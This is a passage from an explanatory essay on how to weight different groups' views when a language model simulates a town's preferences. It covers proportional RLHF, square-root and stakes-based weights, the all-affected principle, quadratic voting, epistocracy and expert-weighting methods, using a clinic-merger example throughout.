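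They also limit what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. In one of their examples, 45% of people prefer an option that narrowly loses under the Borda rule. These people can raise its probability from 0 to 100% by falsely ranking its strongest rival last. Under the new method, a group with population share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above ½(w + 1), which is 72.5% for this group. This general bound is weak for small groups, since it allows a 2% group to reach 51%, but a tighter one applies in many cases. In the clinic example, residents who want to keep the clinic could raise their option from 26% to 35%, which equals their population share, by falsely ranking the bus last.

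Kim and colleagues tested the new method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF recommended films that beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but its α was 0. The most proportional version of the new method recommended films that won 60% of the time, with an average α of 0.49. Groups gained an average of 6.1 percentage points by lying under standard RLHF, and less than 0.1 under an intermediate version of the new method.

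The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on invented data about favourite colours and reached an α of 0.09, so at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. A standard training method scored zero. They also used a larger set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences. There, the most proportional version scored 0.50 against 0.38 when the groups differed over style, and 0.14 against 0.13 when they differed over the level of expertise. The method can run on a language model, but its output in these experiments was still far from proportional.

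The axiom also depends only on each person's first choice. The bus is nobody's last choice, and it is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each of the other options in a head-to-head vote. Exact proportionality would still give it only 20%. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both satisfy their axiom and always choose the Condorcet winner, and they include a setting that trades one aim against the other.

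### A single yes-or-no decision

A chatbot that answers the same contested question thousands of times can give each view in proportion to its share of the population, but the town will decide only once whether to merge its clinic. It could hold a lottery with a 57% chance of merging, matching the share of residents who favor it, but a randomly chosen resident would then have only a 51% chance of getting the preferred result (0.57 × 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.43). If the majority decides, that chance is 57%. For a one-off choice with equal stakes, population weights are a better argument for majority rule than for proportional output.

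Group votes can also exaggerate the majority. Kikuchi and Koriyama point out that the outcome depends on how groups cast their weight as well as how much they have. If each group in the town puts its whole weight behind its majority's view, the merger gets 92% of the weight instead of 57%, because the 40% of infrequent users who oppose it are no longer counted as opposed.

A committee with room for a few viewpoints is a middle option between a single decision and a full spread of answers. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how a small number of rankings can fairly represent a whole population's rankings. It finds that one requirement, pairwise proportionality, cannot be achieved in general but can be if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a scale and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite.

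Majority rule looks worse over a series of decisions. If the same 57% of residents win ten votes in a row, the other 43% get nothing, although every resident counted once each time. A weighted lottery would give them about four of the ten. This is the permanent-minority objection. More accurate population data would not resolve it, because the weights were already correct in every vote.

Many federations give small members more than their population share. Cegielka (2016), in *Degressively proportional apportionment of seats in the European Parliament*, quotes the Treaty of Lisbon, which gives each country between 6 and 96 seats and requires representation to be "degressively proportional". This means a larger country never has fewer seats than a smaller one, but each of its seats represents more people.

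### The square-root rule

A statistical argument for such weights dates to 1946, when Lionel Penrose considered how countries should vote in the new United Nations. Suppose each group sends one delegate, who votes yes or no as the group's majority wishes, and every member decides independently, as if by tossing a coin. A member changes the delegate's vote only if the rest of the group is evenly split. In a group of n people, the chance of this is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.8% for 10,000 people and 0.08% for a million.

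The second group is a hundred times as large, but each of its members is a tenth as likely to sway the delegate. To give everyone equal influence, its delegate should be decisive only ten times as often. Delegates' voting power should therefore grow with the square root of group size. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) finds that member states' voting weights in the Council of the European Union came close to this pattern under the Treaty of Nice. Germany had 15.9% of the population and 8.2% of the votes, while Malta had 0.1% and 0.9%.

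The coin-toss assumption is weak because people in the same country or profession share circumstances, so their opinions tend to move together. Kurz and colleagues study decisions on a scale, such as how many hours a clinic should open. Each delegate takes the position of the group's median member, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. Each member of a group of n people has a 1/n chance of being its median, so for members of different groups to have equal influence, a delegate's chance of being decisive must be proportional to group size.

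If members' opinions are independent, a large group's median varies little from one issue to the next, so its delegate is usually near the centre, where the decisive position tends to be. A group a hundred times as large is about ten times as likely to be at the centre, so it needs only ten times the weight to have influence proportional to its size. When groups are polarised and opinions within each group move together, a large group's delegate is no more likely than any other to be near the centre. The group then needs a hundred times the weight, in direct proportion to its population.

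Kurz and colleagues (2018) show that even slight agreement within groups has this effect when the groups are large. They add that when there are only a few delegates, the weights should make each delegate's influence proportional to their group's population, even if the weights themselves may then not be proportional. They also observe that if people were interchangeable across groups, nobody could object to redrawing the boundaries to make the groups equal in size.

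In a simulation where one persona votes for each group, square-root weights would suit groups that were random slices of the population. But designers usually separate groups such as patients and commuters because their members tend to agree, and proportional weights suit those groups better. The mixture formula avoids this problem because it averages the full spread of answers within each group, and every person already has the same effect on the total.

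### The welfare argument for small groups

*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) defends extra weight for small groups on the assumption that getting one's way has diminishing returns, so another win is worth more to someone who often loses than to someone who nearly always wins. The argument does not assume that people within a group decide independently.

Suppose one country has 52 million people and three others have 16 million each. Each country is equally likely to be for or against any bill, independently of the others. With proportional weights, the large country wins every vote, and each small country gets the result it wants half the time, by chance. With weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the large country loses when the other three all oppose it, which happens in one vote out of eight. The last column uses the square root of a person's success rate as an illustrative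 measure of utility.

| Weights | Large country gets its way | Small countries get their way | Average success | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 16, 16, 16 | 100% | 50% | 76.0% | 0.859 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 75.5% | 0.866 |

People get their way slightly less often overall, but average utility rises because the gains go to those who had been losing more often. Koriyama and colleagues show that diminishing returns generally lead to degressively proportional weights, which increase with a group's size but less than proportionally.

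The argument helps large minorities much more than small ones. In the town, patients and professionals together make up only 10% of the population, so when a decision moves their way, nine people lose a win for each person who gains one. Moving a few decisions therefore raises average utility only if an extra win is worth more than nine times as much to someone who wins half the time as to someone who always wins. With square-root utility, it is worth only 1.4 times as much.

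The model also assumes that groups line up differently from one issue to the next, so even the weakest group wins half the time. A strictly permanent minority, one that disagrees with the majority about everything, would never win a majority vote. Diminishing returns then justify giving it some of the decisions, but how many depends heavily on the utility function. Under square-root utility, a 10% minority gets one decision in 82. Under logarithmic utility, where never winning is infinitely bad, it gets one in ten, its share of the population.

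## Weighting by how much people are affected

Population weights count a resident who last visited the clinic five years ago the same as one who goes there every week. Stakes weights are meant to correct this, and they cut average support for the merger from 57% to 35%. Political philosophers have argued in detail for weights of this kind, mostly with real votes in mind.

### The all-affected principle

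The case for this weighting begins with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law and link its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available.

A vote on a congestion charge in Stockholm shows how the result can depend on who counts as affected. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, recounts that about 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm backed the charge in 2006. Many people in the surrounding municipalities drove into the city and wanted a say. Fourteen of those 25 municipalities held their own referendums, and about 60.2% of their voters voted against it. If all the votes are pooled, about 52.5% are against the charge.

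If only affected people get a vote, the commuters count either fully or not at all, whereas weights can count them partially. Based on these figures, the charge would have won the pooled vote if each vote from outside the city had counted for less than about 40% of a city vote. Fung and Gray think the more natural reading of the principle is that people should have influence in proportion to how much they are affected, though they consider this reading harder to put into practice.

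The principle also needs a rule for which effects count. The philosopher Robert Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds such a wide franchise implausible and would include people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to make. The rival all-subjected principle gives a vote to those who have to obey the laws, which would leave out villagers who live outside the town's boundary but use its clinic. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that this principle has serious problems of its own and works best as one part of the all-affected principle.

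### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." Stakes here include much more than money, but feeling strongly about an issue doesn't give anyone extra power.

Equal votes are then a special case, suited to national elections, where citizens have roughly equal stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that much existing practice already follows the general principle. Towns settle local matters without asking the rest of the country, which would be hard to justify if democracy meant equal power for everybody over everything. Individual rights also fit the principle, since a person alone has a stake in what she thinks and alone decides it. People with no stake get no vote, and *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, stresses that the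 principle excludes people as well as including them. In a simulation, a designer who wrongly judges a group to be unaffected gives it a weight of zero.

Defenders of equal votes usually appeal to equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that respect requires equal consideration of people's interests, which equal votes fail to provide when a majority with little to lose can outvote a minority with much to lose. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, but they don't think its faults count against every unequal scheme. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object that unequal votes would keep citizens from relating as equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that people can relate as moral and social equals even when their votes differ in weight. The objection to unequal votes is a little weaker for a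 simulation, because no resident casts a smaller vote than a neighbour. A published table that gives a commuter a twentieth of a patient's weight could still offend people.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue from autonomy, or control over one's own life. If everyone has equal power over every decision, everyone has equal autonomy but very little of it, because other people settle nearly everything. Shifting power over each decision towards the people it affects most gives each person more control over what matters to them. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) adds the egalitarian argument that people have roughly equal stakes, over the long run, in how the world around them is organised, so having more say on some decisions and less on others should even out.

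### The theorem

The argument from good outcomes rests on a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) be how well person i's interests fare under option x, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Let f be a function that rises with those interests but ever more slowly, such as the square root. The best option is the one with the highest value of

V(x) = Σᵢ f(Iᵢ(x))

This is a prioritarian standard, which means that an improvement counts for more if it goes to someone worse off. When people vote between options x and y, the weight of person i's vote is

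wᵢ(x, y) = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the weighted majority always ranks x and y in the same order as V.

The proof compares the combined weights of the two sides. The people who vote for x are those who do better under x, so their combined weight is the sum of their gains, measured in f. The combined weight of the people who vote for y is the sum of what they would lose under x. Option x wins if the gains exceed the losses, which happens exactly when V(x) is greater than V(y).

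An invented case with two voters shows what f does.

| Voter | Interests if merged | Interests if the clinic stays | Vote | Weight, plain difference | Weight, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 9 | Keep | 8 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Bob | 81 | 64 | Merge | 17 | 9 − 8 = 1 |

Bob wins by 17 to 8 with plain differences, but Ann wins by 2 to 1 with square roots because she is so much worse off.

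The weights belong to a pair of options, as a case with three voters and plain differences shows.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the clinic | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Merge | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Weekly bus | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

With equal votes, keeping the clinic beats the bus, the bus beats merging, and merging beats keeping the clinic, each by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. With votes weighted by stakes, keeping beats merging by 10 to 4, merging beats the bus by 3 to 2, and keeping beats the bus by 10 to 3. This gives the same ranking as the totals: keeping, merging, then the bus. Ann's weight is 10 for keeping versus merging but only 1 for merging versus the bus. Using one average stake for her would get both wrong, so the 1:20:1 ratio for the merger can't simply be reused for a question about the bus.

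The theorem depends on these assumptions:

1. Interests are comparable between people, and the planner who sets the weights has measured the changes correctly.
2. Each pair of options has its own weights.
3. Everyone with a stake votes.
4. Everyone votes according to their own interests.

Berndt Rasmussen shows that the last assumption can be weakened. Some or all voters may instead back whatever is best overall, because their votes only add to the better option's total. Voters who favour part of the group, such as their own families, can cause the worse option to win. Even if voters sometimes make mistakes, a large electorate will almost certainly choose the better option, provided its members are competent enough and their errors are not too closely correlated. Personas written by one model may well share its errors, so adding more of them is a poor substitute for adding voters.

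Another difficulty is that the theorem weights individuals, while the mixture formula weights groups. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents, including 80 regular patients, of whom 16 favour the merger and 64 oppose it. If every patient has a stake of 20 and everyone else has a stake of 1, the weights are 876 for the merger and 1,644 against. But suppose the 16 supporters have a stake of 60 each because they badly need the hospital's specialists, while the 64 opponents have a stake of 10 each. The average patient's stake is still 20, but the totals are now 1,516 for and 1,004 against. A system that weighted the patients as a group by their average stake would reject the merger even though it was the better option.

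Brighouse and Fleurbaey state their principle in terms of power, but the theorem is about weights. They accept the mismatch between power and weights, partly because it nearly disappears in large electorates.

### Three people and three decisions

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighting votes by stakes with a case in which three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who is in favour, and slightly to the other two, who are against. The case requires only that the most affected person's stake in each proposal be larger than the other two people's stakes combined.

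| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (3) | No (1) | No (1) |
| B | No (1) | Yes (3) | No (1) |
| C | No (1) | No (1) | Yes (3) |
| Equal votes | Rejected, 2 to 1 | Rejected, 2 to 1 | Rejected, 2 to 1 |
| Stakes-weighted votes | Accepted, 3 to 2 | Accepted, 3 to 2 | Accepted, 3 to 2 |

If all three proposals pass, each person gains 3 and loses 2, for a net gain of 1. Equal votes reject all three, so everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, even though each vote looks fair on its own. This result depends on the ratio of the stakes. At 2 to 1, every weighted vote is a tie, and below that, all three proposals fail under either rule.

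Berndt Rasmussen gives a more everyday version, in which a pub polls its customers about a Friday night. One third desperately want football on the screen, one third refuse to pay an entrance fee, and one third are allergic to smoke. Each group loses the vote on the issue it cares about and wins the other two, so nobody comes.

Real voters can sometimes avoid this problem by trading votes. A could support Y in return for B's support on X. Personas that a model polls one at a time can't make such deals, so a system that gives them equal weights can't correct for unequal stakes.

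Angell and Huseby conclude that a person's weight in a decision should depend only on how much it affects them, relative to how much it affects others. They base this on autonomy but don't think autonomy should always be maximised, since that could mean taking the vote away from some people to benefit many others.

### A fixed total of votes

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a different scheme in 2014, which Angell and Huseby quote and criticise. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. In the case above, each person could put 0.6 of a vote on their most important proposal and 0.2 on each of the others, and all three would pass by 0.6 to 0.4. The fixed total gives the same results as stakes weights here because A, B and C have equal stakes overall.

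When people's total stakes differ, giving each person one vote to divide among decisions can produce weights that are very different from their stakes. Suppose Ann has a stake of 20 in each of three decisions, about the clinic, the bus and the school, while Bob has a stake of 1 in the clinic and none in the other two. If both divide their votes in proportion to their stakes, Ann puts a third of a vote on the clinic and Bob puts a whole vote on it. Bob then has three times Ann's weight in the clinic decision, although her stake in it is twenty times his.

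Angell and Huseby call the underlying mistake "resource fetishism", meaning the pursuit of equal shares of votes regardless of how those votes affect people's lives. In their example, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and each falls in love with someone in Australia. Australian border rules now affect them equally. But France is more powerful than Sweden, so equalising Albert's and Brita's total power would mean giving Albert a smaller vote in Australia than Brita. Angell and Huseby admit that this is somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca don't explain how to measure a state's power. Ann's case raises the same objection and doesn't depend on such a measure.

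A fixed total does have a practical advantage, because nobody has to measure anyone's stakes and people who exaggerate on one decision lose influence on others. Quadratic voting relies on a similar check. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, propose it because majority rule with equal votes gives too little weight to people with stronger interests. The University of Saskatchewan's *The Power of Two* (2019) explains how a co-operative could use it. Each member gets a fixed number of tokens, for example 100. The number of tokens needed is the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, so one vote takes 1 token, two take 4 and three take 9. A member with 100 tokens could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four issues.

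The budget restrains people only if they have several things to spend it on. If the merger is the only question on the ballot and tokens have no other use, everyone spends all of them and the votes are equal again. Tokens also measure how much people care, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish from how much a decision affects them.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Angell and Huseby also reject the priority that Brighouse and Fleurbaey give to worse-off people through the function f. They fear it could defeat its own purpose. A disadvantaged voter with a mistaken idea of justice might help elect a candidate whose policies leave that voter worse off, which would increase the voter's weight at the next election, and the cycle could repeat. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that good public deliberation will correct mistakes about the effects of policies. The theorem assumes that voters make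 no such mistakes, so its guarantee doesn't hold if deliberation fails to correct them.

Another of their objections does not apply to the theorem, where a person's weight is the change between two options. They describe one person whose life plans depend on a decision and another whom it barely affects, but who has slightly less than justice requires. They think Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have to give the second person the greater stake. With square roots, however, someone who moves from 4 to 4.1 has a weight of about 0.02, while someone who falls from 100 to 50 has a weight of about 2.9.

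Their complaint about who chooses f is harder to answer. People disagree about how much priority the worse off should have, and the choice of f settles that question before anyone votes. In the case of Ann and Bob, switching from plain differences to square roots reversed the outcome. Angell and Huseby have a smaller version of the same problem. They too think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, and they leave open how much more.

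### Wealth

Dahl worried that the all-affected principle might give more say to people who pay more tax. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that there is a precedent, because the old systems that let only property owners vote rested partly on the idea that politics concerned only taxpayers.

Angell and Huseby reply that the money at stake is a poor measure of the interests at stake. A small group of poor people who stand to lose a site central to their way of life may well have more at stake than a billionaire who stands to lose a large sum on one of many investments. Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people, because they have many interests, will still have more influence than some poor people. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* goes further, arguing that people with few resources usually have more at stake in a given agreement because they have less to fall back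 on. A worker who needs the wage can't wait for another job, while an employer can wait for another applicant, so the side with more at stake often has less bargaining power.

These replies work only if the system measures stakes in something other than money. Records of property values and tax payments are easy to find, but few records show how losing a doctor within walking distance affects an elderly patient. A system that used property and tax records as a proxy for stakes would be fully open to Dahl's worry.

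The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different problem. If someone loves a person who chooses to marry somebody else, the rejected lover has a great deal at stake but surely deserves no say. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* answers that people may pursue certain protected interests, such as choosing a partner, without anyone's permission. We must therefore decide which choices proportionality covers before applying it.

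### Disputed stakes and the agenda

Residents who want to win have a reason to exaggerate their stakes. Berndt Rasmussen points out that voters need not have the final word on their own weights. A planner can estimate stakes from proxies such as location and occupation, or from research on how similar decisions have affected groups such as the unemployed or small business owners. The planner could also make extra ballots slow and tedious to fill in, but this works only if everyone values their time equally.

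Disagreement about what counts as a stake is harder to settle. Residents could vote on the definition, but setting the weights for that vote would already require one. Berndt Rasmussen answers that equal votes don't avoid the problem, because someone must still decide who gets a vote, as the Stockholm commuters found. That is a good reason to deny that equal weights are neutral. But the two kinds of weight aren't necessarily equally easy to manipulate, since we can check the patients' share of the town against records, but not the twenty-to-one ratio.

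Whoever writes the options also influences the stakes, because stakes are differences between options. If the council asked only whether to merge this year or next, the patients would lose their clinic either way, and their stake would shrink to one year of longer journeys. Berndt Rasmussen sets this problem aside by assuming a fixed agenda. The weighted majority then picks the better of the two options, even if an influential group has persuaded everyone that a better third option isn't feasible.

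Deciding who is affected is also circular, because affected people should help to write the agenda, but who is affected depends on what the agenda contains. Hultin Rosenberg proposes looking instead at the decisions that the state has the authority and capacity to take. If the town could keep the clinic open, the clinic's patients are affected whether or not that option is on the ballot. This determines who should have a say, but the size of each person's stake still depends on the options.

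### Why vote if the stakes are known?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that stakes show how much a decision would affect someone, not whether they would gain or lose. This is their answer to the objection that a planner who knew everyone's gains and losses could add them up and skip the vote. A patient's reliance on the clinic suggests that the merger matters a lot to her, but it doesn't show whether she dreads the 40 km journey or wants the hospital's specialists. One regular patient in five favours the merger.

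Berndt Rasmussen explains that a planner needs less information to set the weights than to rank the options directly. Ranking them requires knowing which option is better for each person, by how much, how those amounts compare between people, and what they add up to. The planner can set the weights knowing only the amounts and how they compare. People then show which option is better for them by voting, and counting the weighted votes adds up the amounts.

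### When a model estimates the stakes

Berndt Rasmussen suggests that the planner could be "a sophisticated computational device". A language model could fill that role, and it could also simulate the votes. If it does both, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's answer fails, because the model supplies both the direction and the size of each change, and the residents supply neither. The weighted vote is then a roundabout way of adding up the model's own guesses about who gains and who loses.

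The argument from respect fails with it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want people to represent themselves whenever possible, with trustees for those who can't, such as young children and future generations. By that standard, simulating the town's future residents is easier to defend than simulating an adult patient whom the council could ask.

The theorem applies better if residents supply the votes and the model estimates only the stakes. Those estimates will be uncertain, but Berndt Rasmussen cites a proposal by Fleurbaey for this situation, which is to weight votes in proportion to expected stakes. This selects the option with the best expected result. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the merger mattering as much to a patient as to anyone else and to it mattering nine times as much. In the town of 1,000, the merger would bring a net gain of 144 in the first case and a net loss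 of 240 in the second, an expected loss of 48. Weighting patients by the average ratio of 5 also gives a loss of 48, so the vote goes against the merger. The council should still see both cases, since the merger is the better choice in one of them.

All this assumes that the model's probabilities are sound, which a good record at predicting opinions doesn't establish. Suh and colleagues could test their fine-tuned models against real answers because surveys record what people prefer, but surveys don't record how much a merger would change one person's life compared with a neighbour's. Asking personas to rate their own stakes wouldn't fill this gap, because they may use the rating scale differently. Outsiders can test some of the inputs, for example by comparing a forecast of missed appointments with what happened in towns that closed a clinic, but they can't test the final step, which converts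 missed appointments and saved taxes into a common unit. A system may also make that conversion without being asked to, if it gives more weight to people whose predicted sacrifice is larger.

*Affectedness-Proportional Multi-Criteria Participatory Decision-Making* proposes leaving that conversion largely to citizens. Experts and randomly selected citizens would draw up a register of interests, and for each decision a citizens' panel would mark which interests it affects. Everyone would fill in a confidential profile of their circumstances and values, and software would use it to calculate their weight. The proposal covers only executive decisions and keeps equal votes for legislation, because the public tends to see equal votes as a sign of equal worth. It would require a lot of personal information, and Angell and Huseby mention privacy as a possible reason to settle for a less exact scheme.

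Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers having citizens weigh each person's claim by how much the decision affects that person, form a judgement, and then cast votes that need no further weighting. A model could estimate how the merger would change journeys, waiting times and taxes for each group, and the estimates could be published before the vote. Residents could discount an estimate they found implausible, but they could do nothing about the same error in a weight applied to their votes.

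## Weighting by expertise

Predicting what a merger would do to waiting times takes knowledge that most residents lack. Expertise weights give more influence to the people most likely to be right. In the clinic example, giving 80% of the weight to health professionals, who make up 2% of the town, raises average support for the merger from 57% to 72%. One professional then counts as much as 32 regular patients, or 360 people who rarely use the clinic.

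### Votes for the better informed

The best-known scheme of this kind is plural voting, in which everyone has at least one vote and some people have more. Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that when two people share an interest in a decision and disagree about it, the wiser one's opinion should count for more. He thought nobody could judge which of two individuals was wiser, but people could compare large groups fairly accurately. Until a trustworthy system of examinations existed, he would have used occupation and education as the test, giving two or more votes to people such as bankers and university graduates.

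Mill opposed extra votes for property, except as a stopgap, and wanted even the poorest person to be able to earn extra votes by examination. He also held that the educated must never outweigh everyone else combined. The clinic's expertise weights break this rule, which would allow each professional at most 49 votes. Giving each professional two votes would raise support for the merger only from 57.2% to 57.6%. Many interpreters think Mill saw plural voting as a temporary measure, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant it to be permanent.

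The modern term for rule by the knowledgeable is epistocracy. Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* defends it by comparing voters to jurors. A defendant whose jury ignored the evidence has a complaint even if the verdict was correct. Elections, like juries, impose high-stakes decisions on people by force, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters. He would restrict the vote to people who pass a test.

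In the Los Angeles Times (2016), Brennan describes another version, the "simulated oracle", which is closer to what a language model could do. Everyone states their policy preferences, takes a test of political knowledge and gives their demographic details. A statistician then estimates what the same population would want if it were better informed. Suppose that among well-informed residents, support for the merger is 50% for people who rarely use the clinic, 30% for regular patients and 80% for professionals. Weighting these figures by population share gives 49%, compared with residents' actual support of 57%.

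This calculation assumes that, within each group, knowledge explains the difference in opinion between informed and uninformed people. But some infrequent users may know the hospital's waiting times because they have a sick parent, and may oppose the merger for the same reason.

### Expertise about facts and authority over values

The mathematical case for expertise weights applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, gives the example of a sick man whose doctors disagree about which of two treatments will save him. The doctors share an aim, so one side is wrong. When people have competing aims, there may be no correct answer for an expert to know.

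The merger involves disagreement about both facts and values. Suppose a regular patient values shorter waits at 5 points and the 40 km journey at −4. She puts the chance of shorter waits at 40%, so the merger is worth 0.4 × 5 − 4 = −2 to her. If she accepts the professionals' forecast of 70%, it is worth −0.5, and she still opposes it. Another patient, who values the journey at −3, would go from −1 to +0.5 and support the merger. Both patients can defer completely to the professionals about waiting times and still decide for themselves how much a long journey matters.

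The professionals' 80% support for the merger reflects both their forecast and their own values, and they don't depend on the clinic. Giving this figure a large weight gives them authority over the values as well as the forecast. Gilboa and colleagues' method would avoid this by weighting probabilities and utilities separately.

### The jury theorem and the best weights

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the classic argument that many people can judge better than one. Suppose N people, where N is odd, choose between two options, and each independently has the same probability p of choosing the correct one. The probability that the majority is correct is

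P = Σᵢ [N! / (i!(N − i)!)] pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than N/2

If each person's probability of being right (p) is above one half, the probability that the majority is right (P) rises towards 1 as the group grows. With p at 0.6, Mulligan puts P at 75% for 11 people, 84% for 23 and 98% for 101.

When advisers differ in skill, equal votes are usually no longer the best rule. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time. The first is four times as likely to recommend merging when merging is correct as when it is wrong (0.8/0.2). For each of the others, this ratio is 1.5. If both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand and the advisers err independently, we can find the odds that merging is correct by multiplying the ratios of those who favour it and dividing by the ratios of those who oppose it.

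If only the expert favours merging, the odds that merging is correct are 4/1.5⁴, or 0.79 to 1, so keeping the clinic is the better bet. If one of the others joins the expert, the odds are (4 × 1.5)/1.5³, or 1.78 to 1, and merging is the better bet. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

w = log(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman also derive it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). The expert has a weight of 1.39 and the four others have 0.41 each, so the expert's view prevails unless all four oppose it.

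| Rule | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 75.2% |
| Follow the expert | 80.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 80.5% |

Giving every adviser an equal vote works less well than ignoring the four weaker advisers, and the best weights improve on the expert by only half a percentage point. An adviser who guesses at random gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their advice is usually right.

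The best rule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984), by Nitzan and Paroush, sets out when to use a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted majority or a rule biased towards one option. If wrongly closing the clinic is three times as bad as wrongly keeping it open, the odds in favour of merging must exceed 3 to 1. An expert who favours merging would then need two of the others to agree, instead of one. Comparing the harm of the two mistakes requires a value judgement, so even someone using this formula cannot leave everything to the experts.

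### How to measure skill

The formula requires a value of p for each person. Mill's proxies, education and occupation, are only rough guides to who knows more. Mulligan prefers a procedure, Q, which estimates skill from voting records without knowing which past votes were correct. It starts with a guess about each voter's skill and calculates which options were probably correct. It then revises the skill estimates to fit those answers and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In Mulligan's simulation of seven voters and eleven elections, equal votes chose correctly six times and Q's weights did so all eleven times. Mulligan admits to having no idea whether such a system would beat democracy in practice. Q estimates skill from agreement, so a group that shares a mistake can look competent.

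Roger Cooke's classical model, a method from risk analysis, tests experts on questions with known answers. Experts advising on the merger might each estimate how waiting times changed after ten earlier mergers, which the council knows but the experts don't. For each merger, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the chance of the true figure falling below them is 5%, 50% and 95% respectively.

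An expert's calibration score is the probability that someone whose stated chances were exactly right would do at least as badly as the expert did by luck. For example, an expert with one true value below the range, one above it and four on each side of the middle figure within it would score about 0.83. A second expert with three below, three above and two on each side of the middle figure would score about 0.002. Another score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Giving narrower ranges could hardly make up for the second expert's calibration score, which is over 400 times lower than the first's.

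Performance weights have an unfair advantage if analysts test them on the questions used to set them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. They did better because their ranges were more informative, but those ranges were also less well calibrated, so the result depends on how much a decision-maker values precision. In an earlier check, in 2008, Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objects that this method penalises them, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it.

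The evidence modestly favours performance weights when there are enough good test questions. With too few, equal weights may be safer, because errors in estimating skill can reduce accuracy more than the weights improve it. Testing a language model this way is harder, since the outcomes of past mergers may be in its training data. A persona could then score well by recalling the answers and still forecast the next merger badly.

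### Whether knowing better confers authority

Even an expert whose skill is beyond doubt may have no right to decide. A nutritionist may know which diet would be best for you but can't force you to follow it. Writing in Cato Unbound (2006), the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to argue that economists should have more votes because they know best. As Brennan summarises Estlund's view, the case for epistocracy claims that some political questions have correct answers, that some citizens know more of those answers, and that knowing more justifies having authority over people who know less. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

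Brennan replies that epistocracy needs only the weaker claim that incompetence is a reason not to give someone power over others. This reply supports excluding incompetent voters better than it supports giving some competent voters more weight than others. It could justify ignoring an adviser who knows nothing about waiting times, but it couldn't justify giving a professional as much weight as 360 other residents. *Estlund on Epistocracy* also argues that Estlund's objections don't rule out every form of rule by the knowledgeable.

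The authority objection is much weaker when the weights apply to forecasts. A council that relies on a professional's estimate of waiting times doesn't give the professional authority over anyone, as long as residents' values determine what to do about them.

### Hidden biases among the educated

Estlund's other objection, the demographic objection, is that the experts might not decide better. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he grants that a well-educated population tends to govern more wisely, but it doesn't follow that giving extra votes to the educated part of a population would improve its decisions. Educated people may disproportionately share features that do more harm than their education does good.

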